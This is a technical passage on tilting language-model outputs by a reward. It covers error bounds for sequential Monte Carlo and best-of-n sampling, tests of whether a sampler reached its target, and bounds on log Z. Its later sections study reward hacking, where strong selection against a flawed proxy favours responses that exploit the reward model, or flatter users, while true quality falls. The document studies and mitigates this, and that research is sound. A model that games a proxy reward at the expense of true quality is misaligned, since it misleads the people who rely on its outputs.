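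Backtracking can't correct an error in the final score, because that error changes the target distribution. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) considers targets that multiply the base probability by a verifier's score raised to a power α, which is the same as tilting by the logarithm of the score with strength α. If that logarithm is off by at most δ, each response's unnormalised weight is off by a factor of at most e^(αδ). With δ = 0.1, this bound is 1.11 at α = 1 and 2.72 at α = 10. The paper recommends treating α as a measure of how far to trust the verifier.

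### How accurate the estimates need to be

For exact soft values, exp(S(s)) equals the average of exp(S(sa)) over the next token a. An estimate has *Bellman error* ε if the two sides of this equation agree to within a factor of 1 + ε at every prefix. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) shows how this error limits what a sampler can do over T steps, where a step may be a token or a whole sentence.

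For token-by-token steering with one particle, the total variation distance from the target is at most 2Tε. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so with T = 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. A decoder with a larger error may still do reasonably well, because this is only an upper bound.

Zhu and Lu's lower bound applies to every algorithm that can only sample from the base model and query the estimate. In the worst case, the number of operations needed to get within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where ε is the error per step and T is the number of steps. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 575 for 100 steps and 4 × 10²⁷ for 1,000. If ε is about 1/T, the factor stays below 2 at any length. Efficient sampling over long responses can therefore be guaranteed only if the error per step shrinks as the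 number of steps grows. One way to achieve this is to score whole sentences instead of tokens, which reduces T but gives each step more possible outcomes.

For SMC with the base model adding each step, Zhu and Lu prove that

$$N\ge\frac{L^6\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}$$

particles are enough for a distance of at most δ. Here L limits the factor by which the estimated value can change in one step. When ε is about 1/T, the number grows only in proportion to T, but it can still be enormous. With L = 2, T = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the formula asks for about 12 million particles. Zhu and Lu also analyse a method that generates whole responses with one particle and corrects them with Metropolis–Hastings steps. Its running time grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, compared with 1/δ for SMC.

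The lower bound is consistent with VGB's tolerance of a constant ε because the two papers measure error differently. Rohatgi and colleagues compare an estimate with the true value, while Zhu and Lu compare it with the estimates one step later, which gives the Bellman error. Small errors of this second kind can multiply when they are in the same direction, so a Bellman error of 0.1 allows an estimate 100 steps from the end to be wrong by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. VGB's first guarantee rules out an error that large. If the Bellman error is at most 1/T, no estimate is wrong by more than a factor of e, and both guarantees apply.

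Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give a bound for SMC that depends on the average error of the values and therefore tolerates a few badly scored prefixes. If the tilted distribution makes no next token more than C times as likely as the base model does, the total variation distance is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C\,(D+1)}{N}}$$

where D measures how far the estimated distribution of prefixes is from the true one. D is zero for exact values, but the bound still requires N to grow like H². Part of this growth is unavoidable. Golowich and colleagues prove that SMC can need at least on the order of √H particles even with exact values, although the exact next-token rule needs only one. The cause is that resampling normalises the weights across the batch, so each particle's survival depends on the others.

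Their remedy is to fill the next generation by rejection. The algorithm picks an existing prefix at random, extends it, and keeps the result with probability proportional to the new value divided by the old one. It repeats this until it has N particles. With one particle and exact values, this is the exact next-token rule. But when the values are wrong by even a constant factor, any method that discards prefixes without using later scores needs more particles as sequences get longer, with the number growing at least nearly as fast as log H.

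To test the theory on a task with a known target, Golowich and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt as the base model and with another prompt as the target, so they could compute exact values and sample from both. In one experiment, the prompts asked for a short story, and the value estimates were skewed towards a different style, such as a news article, by an error that shrank to zero by the last of 64 tokens. Across 50 such estimates, SMC with 32 particles had larger sampling errors when the estimates were less accurate. With exact values, its errors still grew with the difference between the base model and the target. In another test, with 2 to 128 particles, SMC sampled more accurately than both best-of-n and weighting without resampling.

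Golowich and colleagues tested SMC on mathematics problems, using a small Qwen2.5 model to generate solutions and a separate seven-billion-parameter model to score partial ones. SMC with 32 particles, returning the highest-scoring one, was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, with similar results on AIME. They then made the scores sharper or flatter on ten of the MATH500 problems and returned a random particle. Scores that led to a larger estimated error in the distribution of prefixes often gave higher accuracy, the opposite of what the sampling theory predicts. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct solution. Losing correct solutions increases the sampling error but does no harm when one correct answer is enough.

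## Checking whether a sampler has reached the tilted distribution

The mathematics results of Golowich and colleagues suggest that a good benchmark score doesn't show that a sampler has reached the tilted distribution. The variance identity gives a more direct test, because we can estimate both sides of it from the sampler's own scored outputs.

### Comparing the slope with the variance

Run the sampler at two nearby strengths, β₁ and β₂, and score N responses at each. If the sampler is exact, the slope of mean reward between the two strengths should roughly equal the average of the two variances:

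$$\frac{\hat m_2-\hat m_1}{\beta_2-\beta_1}\;\approx\;\frac{\hat V_1+\hat V_2}{2}$$

In the running example, expected reward rises from 1.064 at β = 1 to 1.216 at β = 1.25, a slope of 0.605. The variances at those strengths are 0.617 and 0.588, which average 0.603. The slope differs slightly from this average because the variance doesn't change linearly between the two strengths.

Most of the noise is in the slope, because dividing by a small gap in β magnifies the error in the two means. The slope's standard error is √((V₁ + V₂)/N) divided by the gap. The last column below gives the number of responses needed at each strength to reduce this error to 10% of the slope.

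| Strengths | True slope | Average variance | Responses needed at each strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.05 | 0.616 | 0.616 | 130,000 |
| 1 and 1.25 | 0.605 | 0.603 | 5,300 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.523 | 0.502 | 370 |

A very small gap is therefore a poor choice. Widening it to 1 creates a 4% mismatch even for a perfect sampler, but cuts the number of responses needed by a factor of more than 300.

The responses can come from many prompts if both runs use the same prompts. The variance must then be the average of the variances within each prompt. When each prompt has only a few responses, dividing its sum of squared deviations by one less than its number of responses keeps the variance estimate from being too low.

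Soft best-of-n fails this test when n is too small. Its slope is the average variance within a batch, while the variance of its outputs also includes differences between batches. For soft best-of-4 at β = 1 in the running example, the slope is 0.300 and the output variance is 0.580. The two numbers get closer as n grows, so their ratio is a rough guide to whether n is large enough.

### The same test in molecular simulation

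Physicists have a stricter check for molecular simulations. A simulation at a fixed temperature should produce each configuration with probability proportional to exp(−βE), where E is its energy and β is the inverse temperature. This is a tilt with negative energy as the reward. *Simple quantitative tests to validate sampling from thermodynamic ensembles* (Shirts, 2012) compares the whole distribution of energies at two temperatures instead of just the mean and variance.

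In terms of rewards, the tilted probability of earning reward r is the base probability of earning r, times exp(βr)/Z. Dividing the probability at one strength by that at another cancels the unknown base probability:

$$\log\frac{P_{\beta_2}(r)}{P_{\beta_1}(r)}=(\beta_2-\beta_1)\,r-\log\frac{Z(\beta_2)}{Z(\beta_1)}$$

The log-ratio is a linear function of reward, and its slope is the gap in β. In the running example, the log-ratios between β = 1 and β = 2 are −1.346, −0.346 and 0.654 for rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so they rise by exactly 1 per unit of reward. Unlike the comparison of slope and variance, this relation is exact for any gap in β.

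If the reward takes many values, one can sort them into bins and fit a line. Shirts prefers a method without bins, which amounts to logistic regression. One pools equal numbers of responses from the two runs and uses each response's reward to predict which run it came from. The fitted coefficient on the reward should equal β₂ − β₁.

To test how small an error this check can detect, Shirts drew 500,000 samples at each of two inverse temperatures 0.6 apart and added noise of about 0.06% to the recorded energies. The fitted coefficient was 0.594 instead of 0.6, an error of more than five standard errors, although the plots looked no different. With a gap of 0.1 or 1.4, the same noise produced an error of only about one standard error. His rule of thumb is to choose strengths whose mean energies differ by roughly the sum of the two standard deviations. Language-model developers will rarely have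 half a million responses, but 5,000 at each of β = 1 and β = 2 would be enough to estimate the coefficient in the running example to within about 3%.

### Wrong samplers that pass

A sampler that has reached the tilted distribution passes both tests, but so does one that exactly tilts the wrong base model, because the tests check only whether the outputs at two strengths are related as tilts should be.

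Suppose a developer forgets to apply the usual temperature setting, so the sampler starts from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Between β = 1 and β = 1.25, the slope of its expected reward (0.544) nearly equals its average reward variance (0.543). But its expected reward at β = 1 is 1.350 instead of 1.064.

Shirts names two other faults that his test can't detect. A sampler may favour some states over others with the same energy, or it may never leave one region of the space. *Uncertainty Quantification for Molecular Dynamics* (2018) repeats the second warning and adds that properties other than energy may still be wrong. A Markov chain over responses can fail in the second way. If it never changes the opening sentence, its rewards can pass the test while its responses cover only a small part of the tilted distribution.

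Two checks that take little compute catch some of these faults. At β = 0, the sampler should reproduce the base model, including its average response length and mix of openings. At weak tilts, where a reweighted batch of base-model responses still has a large effective sample size, the sampler's averages should match the batch's reweighted averages. Neither check is much use at strong tilts, where the usual method is to estimate log Z.

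### Why estimates of log Z come out low

The divergence of a sampler q from the tilted distribution is KL(q‖p) − β𝔼_q[r] + log Z, by the identity used earlier to prove that the tilt is optimal. If the sampler's output probabilities can be computed, as with a fine-tuned network, its own outputs give the first two terms, so only log Z is missing. The obvious estimate draws n responses from the base model, averages exp(βr) over them to get Ẑ, and takes the logarithm. Ẑ is correct on average, because Z is the base model's average of exp(βr). Its logarithm is too low on average. The logarithm is a concave function, so an overestimate of Z raises it by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Jensen's inequality makes this precise:

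$$\mathbb{E}[\log\hat Z]\;\le\;\log\mathbb{E}[\hat Z]=\log Z$$

In the running example at β = 1, log Z is 0.768. The average of log Ẑ is 0.500 with one draw and 0.675 with four. For a large number of draws n, this average is below log Z by about C/(2n), where C is the constant from the soft best-of-n bound, here 0.783. An estimate of log Z that is too low makes the sampler look closer to its target than it is, and can make the estimated divergence negative.

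Increasing n until the estimate stops changing is not a reliable cure, since every batch may miss the same rare high-reward responses.

### Bounds from both sides

An upper bound on log Z requires exact samples from the tilted distribution. Replacing one of the n base-model draws, at a random position, with an exact sample and then computing log Ẑ as before gives an estimate that is too high on average.

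The second procedure for producing a batch makes each batch Ẑ/Z times as likely as the first does. The average of log(Ẑ/Z) over batches from the second procedure is therefore a KL divergence. This can't be negative, so the average of log Ẑ over those batches is at least log Z. Under the first procedure, log Ẑ falls below log Z on average, by the KL divergence in the other order.

The gap between the bounds also limits the sampler's error. Pick one response from each batch with probability proportional to exp(βr). For batches from the first procedure, this is soft best-of-n. For batches from the second, it gives exact tilted samples. Picking one response from a batch can't increase a KL divergence, so

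$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{sampler}\,\|\,p_\beta)+\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,\text{sampler})\;\le\;\text{upper bound}-\text{lower bound}$$

With four draws in the running example, the bounds on log Z are 0.675 and 0.859, so the sum of the two divergences is at most 0.184. The true sum is 0.083.

The upper bound also reveals when ordinary batches miss rare responses. In the earlier example, the base model passes a verifier once in a thousand attempts, with β = 8 and batches of 100. The true log Z is 1.38, but most batches contain no success, so the lower bound is only 0.33. Exact tilted samples pass 75% of the time, which raises the upper bound to 2.70. The gap of 2.4 nats is a clear warning that the effective sample size doesn't give when a batch contains no success.

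Zhao and colleagues extended these bounds to sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). In SMC, Ẑ is the product over steps of the average particle weight, and it is correct on average no matter which scores guide the intermediate steps. For the upper bound, the algorithm includes an exact sample among the particles and keeps its prefix through every resampling step. *Measuring the non-asymptotic convergence of sequential Monte Carlo samplers using probabilistic programming* (Cusumano-Towner, 2016) had earlier bounded the same sum of divergences for SMC on statistical models, given a separate gold-standard sampler.

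The main limitation is the need for exact samples, because a developer who can easily draw them doesn't need another sampler. The bounds are most useful for validating a fast sampler on prompts and tilt strengths where rejection sampling is slow but still feasible. Both bounds are also averages, so estimates from a few runs can fall on the wrong side of log Z.

### What the bounds revealed

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a small story-writing model produce text that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one such story. Drawing up to 2,048 complete stories from the base model and scoring them generally found none, which left the lower bound useless. SMC with learned prefix scores eventually brought the bounds together. Using those scores to choose each token did so with far fewer samples, and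 resampling then made no visible difference.

They then used log Z to measure how far several learned samplers were from their targets. For toxicity and sentiment, the target was the base model tilted by the log of a classifier's probability. In the infilling task, the model wrote 15 tokens to fit the ten that followed. Exact target samples were easy to get for this task, because the first 15 tokens of a 25-token base-model text are an exact sample given its last ten. PPO trains the sampler to reduce KL(sampler‖target), and distributional policy gradient (DPG) trains it to reduce KL(target‖sampler). The other two methods steer token by token with learned scores. Each cell gives KL(sampler‖target), then KL(target‖sampler), in nats.

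| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prefix scores | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.9, 8.9 |
| FUDGE | 3.24, 2.00 | 1.01, 0.77 | 60.9, 19.9 |
| DPG | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.3, 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.4, 14.1 |

On toxic stories, PPO does best by the first measure but worse than both DPG and contrastive scores by the second, which would be expected if PPO leaves out some kinds of toxic story. Measuring only one direction would have missed this difference.

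Without exact samples, the lower bound can still help rank samplers. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) shows that the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z minus the sampler's divergence from its target. Since log Z is the same for every sampler on a given prompt and target, a higher average suggests that a sampler is closer to the target, but doesn't prove it, because the bound may be looser for one sampler than for another.

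Golowich and colleagues object that the divergence bound may be far from tight and that it can't be used to compare SMC with other methods. They also found that, even in a fairly simple setting, they had too few particles for SMC to come close to its target by this standard.

### Starting with a problem small enough to enumerate

The best first test uses multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. These questions have at most five possible responses, so a developer can compute every tilted probability exactly, run the sampler a thousand times and compare how often each response appears with its probability.

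A thousand runs are enough to detect substantial errors. In the running example at β = 1, a correct sampler gives about 279, 379 and 343 counts of A, B and C on average, each with a standard deviation of about 15. Soft best-of-4 gives about 380, 396 and 224. This test also detects a wrong base model, which the slope test misses.

One-token answers can't reveal errors that build up over a response. Three-token answers over five symbols can reveal some of these errors, and the 125 possible answers are few enough to enumerate. For long responses, the prompt-switching task of Golowich and colleagues has a known target distribution. The reward is a response's log-probability under a second prompt minus its log-probability under the original prompt, so tilting at β = 1 gives exactly the model's distribution for the second prompt, and log Z is zero.

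Golowich and colleagues compared SMC's outputs with exact samples by measuring the difference in the average log-probability that the model gave each set under the two prompts. This difference is always zero for identical distributions, but a zero doesn't prove that the distributions are identical. In the experiment with 50 skewed value estimates, the measure had a correlation of 0.81 with the error of those estimates.

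### Symptoms and causes

Sampling noise can make the measured mean reward fall as β rises even when the sampler is correct, so it should be checked before looking for a bug. In the running example, with 100 responses at each of β = 1 and β = 1.25, a perfect sampler gives a lower mean at β = 1.25 about 8% of the time.

| Symptom as β rises | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of the tilting reward falls | Noise, or a sampler error such as steering by expected reward | Compute the standard error, then test on an enumerable problem |
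| Mean reward levels off below the known maximum | Too few draws or particles | Hold β fixed and double the number |
| Mean reward rises more slowly than the variance predicts | Too few draws, or an approximate sampler | Increase n and see whether the two numbers converge |
| Slope and variance agree, but mean reward is wrong at weak tilts | Wrong temperature, truncation or prompt format in the base model | Compare outputs at β = 0 with the base model |
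| The tilting reward rises while another measure of quality falls | The reward is a poor proxy | Reduce β or change the reward, since a better sampler won't help |
| Nothing changes | Every response to a given prompt earns the same reward | Measure the variance within prompts; if it isn't zero, check that the reward reaches the sampler |

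## When the reward is only a proxy for what is wanted

Tilting uses a proxy reward r, which can differ from the true reward v, the quality people want. As β rises, the expected value of v changes at a rate equal to the covariance of v and r under the tilted distribution. This covariance can start positive and turn negative, in which case raising β improves the responses on average at first and then makes them worse.

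### The covariance identity

As β increases, each response's probability changes at the rate p_β(y)[r(y) − m(β)], where m is the expected proxy reward. Multiplying this rate by v(y) and adding over all responses gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[v]=\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[v\,(r-m(\beta))\big]=\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(v,r)$$

Setting v = r gives the variance identity. The formula holds for any quantity v, including ones nobody meant to change. In the running example, the covariance of response length and reward under the base model is 7.5, so expected length initially rises at 7.5 words per unit of β. Expected length is 17 words at β = 0 and 27.5 at β = 1.

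The identity also applies to the probability P of any group of responses, such as those that flatter the user. The covariance is then P times the difference between the group's average reward and the overall average m. As the tilt strengthens, the group becomes more common while its average reward is above m, and rarer once it is below. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses the same algebra for tilts over contexts and notes that the proxy's average can rise while the true value falls.

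Suppose that the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, while their proxy rewards are still 0, 1 and 2. Response C might exploit a flaw in the reward model, which ranks it first although it is worthless. The expected true reward is then simply the probability of B:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[v]=\frac{0.3}{0.6\,e^{-\beta}+0.3+0.1\,e^{\beta}}$$

The denominator is smallest when e^(2β) = 6, so the true mean peaks at β = ½ ln 6, about 0.90. It rises from 0.300 at β = 0 to 0.380 at the peak, then falls back to 0.300 at β = ln 6 ≈ 1.79 and to 0.268 at β = 2. The proxy mean rises over the whole range, from 0.500 to 1.587. The slope test for samplers can't detect the decline in the true mean either, because it uses only the proxy.

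A positive correlation between proxy and true reward under the base model, here 0.49, guarantees only that the mean true reward rises at first. The true reward gained per unit of proxy reward is their covariance divided by the proxy's variance, which is also the slope of the least-squares line for predicting v from r. This slope is 0.33 at β = 0, 0.15 at β = 0.5 and −0.41 at β = 2.

Sargood and colleagues give an exact formula for the whole gain, Cov₀(v, e^(βr))/Z, where Cov₀ is the covariance under the base model. At β = 1 the formula gives 0.079, which matches the rise from 0.300 to 0.379.

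### What reverses the sign

If e = r − v is the proxy's error, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(v,r)=\mathrm{Var}_\beta(v)+\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(v,e)$$

The variance of v is never negative, so the mean true reward can fall only if errors tend to be more positive for responses with low true reward. In the example, the error is 2 for C and zero for A and B.

| β | Proxy mean | True mean | Var(v) | Cov(v, e) | Cov(v, r) |
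|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.210 | −0.060 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.362 | 0.231 | −0.144 | 0.087 |
| 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.380 | 0.236 | −0.236 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.064 | 0.379 | 0.235 | −0.260 | −0.024 |
| 2 | 1.587 | 0.268 | 0.196 | −0.353 | −0.157 |
| 4 | 1.944 | 0.052 | 0.049 | −0.098 | −0.049 |

The variance of v changes little up to β = 1, while the error term grows to more than four times its initial size as C becomes common. The split requires v and r to be on the same scale, but the sign of Cov(v, r), and therefore the turning point, doesn't depend on the scale.

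Errors that are independent of the true reward never reverse the gain. Since exp(βr) is the product of exp(βv) and exp(βe), a tilt acts on v and e separately and leaves them independent. Cov(v, e) therefore stays zero, and the true mean rises at a rate equal to the variance of v, however large the errors are, as long as the average of exp(βe) is finite. However, part of the divergence from the base model comes from favouring responses whose errors happen to raise the proxy reward, which does not increase the true reward.

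We can also predict how tilting affects the true reward from g(r), the average true reward of responses with proxy reward r. Tilting doesn't change g, because responses with equal proxy rewards keep their relative odds. If g never decreases as r increases, the mean true reward never falls as β rises.

If g rises and then falls, the true mean can turn down only once. It equals some level c exactly when

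$$\sum_r p(r)\,[g(r)-c]\,e^{\beta r}=0$$

where p(r) is the base probability of reward r. By a version of Descartes' rule of signs, this equation has no more solutions in β than its coefficients have sign changes when listed in order of reward. For c = 0.3 in the example, the coefficients are −0.18, 0.21 and −0.03. They change sign twice, and the two solutions are β = 0 and β = ln 6. With a single-peaked g, a developer can therefore raise β until the true mean starts to fall and be sure that no higher peak lies beyond, apart from estimation error.

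### Evidence that true reward falls

Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, means pushing a proxy so hard that the true reward falls. Dandapanthula and colleagues credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) with measuring how true reward degrades as optimisation against a learned proxy gets stronger. Later work has focused on when best-of-n overoptimises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studied cases in which true reward has a single peak as selection gets stronger. Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a more pessimistic selection rule meant to keep improving as n grows.

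Aminian and colleagues analyse the *regret* of best-of-n and soft best-of-n, which is how far their expected true reward falls short of the best achievable. They rescale both rewards to run uniformly from 0 to 1 under the base model and measure the proxy's error for a prompt by

$$\varepsilon_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{\beta (v-r)^2}\big]$$

This measure approaches the mean squared error as β → 0 and the largest squared error as β → ∞. Suppose the proxy is wrong by 0.9 on one response in a thousand and exact on the rest. The measure is then 0.0008 as β → 0, 0.15 at β = 10 and 0.81 as β → ∞, so a flaw that hardly affects average accuracy can dominate the measure under strong selection.

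Their bound on the divergence between soft best-of-n with the true reward and with the proxy is proportional to the square root of ε_β. They conclude from theory and experiments that soft best-of-n is less prone to overoptimisation than best-of-n, especially with a poor proxy. The theoretical part compares upper bounds on regret, and a method with a smaller upper bound doesn't necessarily have smaller regret.

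Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent evidence in *Whether or Where?*. They rank each prompt's responses by proxy score and let Q(u) be the average true reward at percentile u. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then the average of Q weighted by nu^(n−1). For large n, almost all the weight is on the top percentiles, and at n = 64 about half of it is above the 99th. They prove that, as n grows, the expected true reward of best-of-n can't switch between rising and falling more times than Q does as u increases. This is the counterpart of the rule for tilts above.

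Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each problem from MATH-500 and GSM8K, then scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy did not fall by a statistically supported amount at any n up to 256. The clearest failure came from a Tulu reward model that received only the answers to MATH-500. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8. When they replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the chat format, the fall was under one point and could have been noise, so the missing question doesn't fully explain the failure.

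They then used public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 13 learned reward models on five tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a programming benchmark. With one of these six models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by n = 32. With three others, accuracy at n = 32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower than with a single random response.

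Overoptimisation was therefore uncommon in this sample but severe where it occurred. The dataset dates from 2024, so its reward models are now old, and 32 responses per prompt are too few to test much stronger selection. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores is nearly undetectable until n is about 1/δ, so no finite batch can show that larger values of n are safe.

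### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that a penalty on KL divergence doesn't prevent overoptimisation if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution over outputs can then have a very high proxy reward and a tiny divergence from the base model, with almost no gain in true reward.

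If we move a fraction ε of the base model's probability to responses whose proxy reward r is above t, the divergence from the base model is at most ε log(1/P(r > t)). Suppose that P(r > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1. With ε = 1% and t = 10,000, the proxy mean rises by at least 100, but the divergence is at most 0.28 nats. With ε = 0.1% and t = 1,000,000, the proxy mean rises by about 1,000 or more, and the divergence is at most about 0.04 nats. The mean true reward can change by at most ε times the range of the true reward. An exponential tail doesn't allow such large proxy gains at such small divergences, because log(1/P(r > t)) grows in proportion to t, so the divergence grows in proportion to the extra proxy reward.

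The same distinction determines how best-of-n behaves. Gui and colleagues assume the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. The second column below gives their limits for the expected true reward as n grows. The third column follows from the product rule for independent errors.

| Distribution of errors | True mean of best-of-n as n grows | Exact tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Approaches the highest true reward | Exists at every β, and its true mean approaches the same limit |
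| Laplace with scale b (exponential tails) | Levels off at the mean of v tilted at strength 1/b | Exists only for β below 1/b, and its true mean approaches the same level |
| Student-t (heavy tails) | Returns to the base model's mean | Doesn't exist for any positive β |

When the proxy's errors have heavy tails, a sufficiently extreme score provides almost no information about true reward, because a huge error is the more likely explanation. In simulations with n up to 512, mean true reward rose and then fell for all Student-t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the tails are much closer to Gaussian, it was still rising at n = 512.

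Gaussian errors can also be harmful when their size depends on the true reward. If the errors vary most among the worst responses, the highest proxy scores come mostly from those responses, and best-of-n can do worse than a random choice. This also happened in the simulations, in one case even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

**Finite response sets.** With finitely many responses and finite rewards, a tilt exists at every β. If the rewards lie in an interval of width R, the proxy gain is at most R√(KL/2), so it can't stay large as the divergence goes to zero. For a small enough tilt, the true gain is close to β Cov₀(v, r), which is positive whenever the proxy and true reward are positively correlated under the base model. The extreme result of Kwa and colleagues therefore doesn't carry over literally to language models.

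However, "small enough" can be very small. If we add a response D to the running example with base probability one in a million, proxy reward 20 and true reward 0, the covariance under the base model is still 0.150. But the true mean now peaks at 0.356 near β = 0.49, drops to 0.128 by β = 0.75 and is 0.002 at β = 1, where D has 99.6% of the probability.

With D, the proxy gain at β = 0.5 is 0.565, almost the same as without D at β = 1. The divergence is lower with D (0.204 nats instead of 0.297), but so is the true gain (0.056 instead of 0.079). A plot of proxy reward against divergence would therefore make the example with D look better.

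An approximate sampler can protect against such responses. Soft best-of-1,000 returns D at most 1,000 times as often as the base model does, which is at most 0.1% of the time at any β. An exact sampler at β = 1 would return it almost every time. A more accurate sampler can therefore produce worse outputs if the target distribution is bad.

### How far apart two tilts are

If a developer tilts by r instead of v, the variance of the error also determines how far the result is from the intended distribution. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, consider a path of rewards from v to r, r_s = (1 − s)v + sr, with s running from 0 to 1. Write p_v and p_r for the tilts by v and r at the same strength β. Then

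$$\mathrm{KL}(p_r\,\|\,p_v)=\beta^2\!\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_s(r-v)\,ds,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_v\,\|\,p_r)=\beta^2\!\int_0^1 (1-s)\,\mathrm{Var}_s(r-v)\,ds$$

where Var_s is the variance under the tilt by r_s.

The proof uses the fact that p_r is p_v tilted by the error r − v. The strength of this tilt increases from 0 to β along the path, so the formula for a tilt's divergence from its base gives the first integral. The second integral is the same divergence with the two distributions swapped.

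In the three-response example at β = 1, KL(p_r‖p_v) is 0.334 nats and KL(p_v‖p_r) is 0.220. Sargood and colleagues show that KL(p_v‖p_r) is close to β²Var₀(r − v)/2 for small β, which gives 0.18 here. This is too low because the approximation uses only the variance under the base model, while the variance of the error r − v grows along the path from the tilt by v (0.25) to the tilt by r (0.90). For the same reason, testing a reward model only on ordinary responses can understate the damage from tilting by it.

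If v and r are jointly Gaussian under the base model, the variance stays constant along the path. Karczewski and colleagues show that the divergence between the two tilts is then (1 − R²) KL(base‖p_v), where R² is the fraction of the variance of v that the proxy explains. Their linear predictors of six molecular properties had R² values between 0.585 and 0.798 on held-out molecules. Under the Gaussian assumption, tilting by one of these predictors would leave 20% to 42% of KL(base‖p_v).

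By the optimality identity, tilting by r instead of v lowers the KL-penalized reward, which is the expected true reward minus KL(q‖p)/β, by exactly KL(p_r‖p_v)/β. In the example at β = 1, the penalized reward is 0.416 for the tilt by v, 0.082 for the tilt by r, and 0.300 for the base model. The proxy tilt therefore has a lower penalized reward than the base model, even though its expected true reward is higher.

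### Setting the strength with true labels

The easiest remedy is to choose β by true reward. If people label the true rewards of a scored batch of base-model responses, we can estimate the mean true reward at each β with the same weights we use for the mean proxy reward, and so see where to stop increasing β. In the three-response example, the true gain at β = 1 is 0.079, and 200 labelled responses estimate it with a standard error of about 0.024. A rough estimate of the best β is often enough, because the mean true reward is nearly flat around its peak.

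Picking the highest point on a noisy curve exaggerates the gain, so the gain should be checked on a second set of labels. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues used half of each dataset to detect reward models whose top-scored responses were worse than average and to choose a lower n for them, and the other half to measure the effect. Compared with always using n = 32, lowering n for these models raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points over the six flagged ones.

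A soft version of best-of-n gained 9.2 points on the same six combinations. Over all 65, it gained almost as much as the limit did. The reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs also predicted failures about as well as its top scores did. Examining the top scores is therefore mainly useful for finding which values of n are at risk. It requires true labels for a whole batch of responses per prompt, which are easy to get for code with tests but hard to get when they depend on expert judgement.

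*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposed HedgeTune, which uses true rewards to choose the strength of a selection method. For a tilt, the aim is to find the β at which Cov_β(v, r) reaches zero. Wang and colleagues tested what they regard as essentially the same method on multiple-choice science questions. They paired the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B with an artificial proxy whose error rate they set, and fitted β on 200 labelled questions, with β restricted to zero or above. When the proxy was right 40% of the time or less, the fitted β was zero and accuracy stayed at the base model's 63.4%.

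Wang and colleagues got better results with very poor proxies when they allowed negative values, because a proxy that usually picks a wrong answer shows which answer to avoid. Each answer was a single letter, so the experiment didn't test whether the method finds rare flaws in long responses.

Choosing a better β can't correct the proxy's ranking of the responses; that requires a different reward. In the example, tilting by the proxy gives a mean true reward of at most 0.380, while tilting by the true reward gives 0.538 at β = 1.

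### Combining several rewards

Suppose a reward g is fitted to true labels so that it equals the average of v given one or more proxy scores. Under the base model, the covariance of g with v then equals the variance of g, so a small tilt by g never lowers the true mean. In the example, A, B and C have different proxy rewards, so g equals v exactly and the flaw disappears.

The fit has to be flexible enough to do more than rescale the proxy. In the example, the best straight line for predicting v from r has a slope of 1/3, so tilting by it is the same as tilting by r with β divided by three. Any linear correction with a positive slope to a single proxy only rescales β in this way. Best-of-n isn't affected by any correction that preserves the ranking.

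The method of Sargood and colleagues, MARTINI, fits a combination of several cheap rewards to a small set of true scores or rankings. The expected squared error of any combination g is

$$\mathbb{E}_0[(v-g)^2]=\mathbb{E}_0[\mathrm{Var}_0(v\mid\text{proxies})]+\mathbb{E}_0\big[(g-\mathbb{E}_0[v\mid\text{proxies}])^2\big]$$

More labels or a better fit can reduce only the second term. The first term is the variation in true reward that the proxies don't capture, so reducing it requires more informative proxies. The guarantee is weaker with rankings instead of scores, because the fitted reward may differ from the conditional average even with unlimited data.

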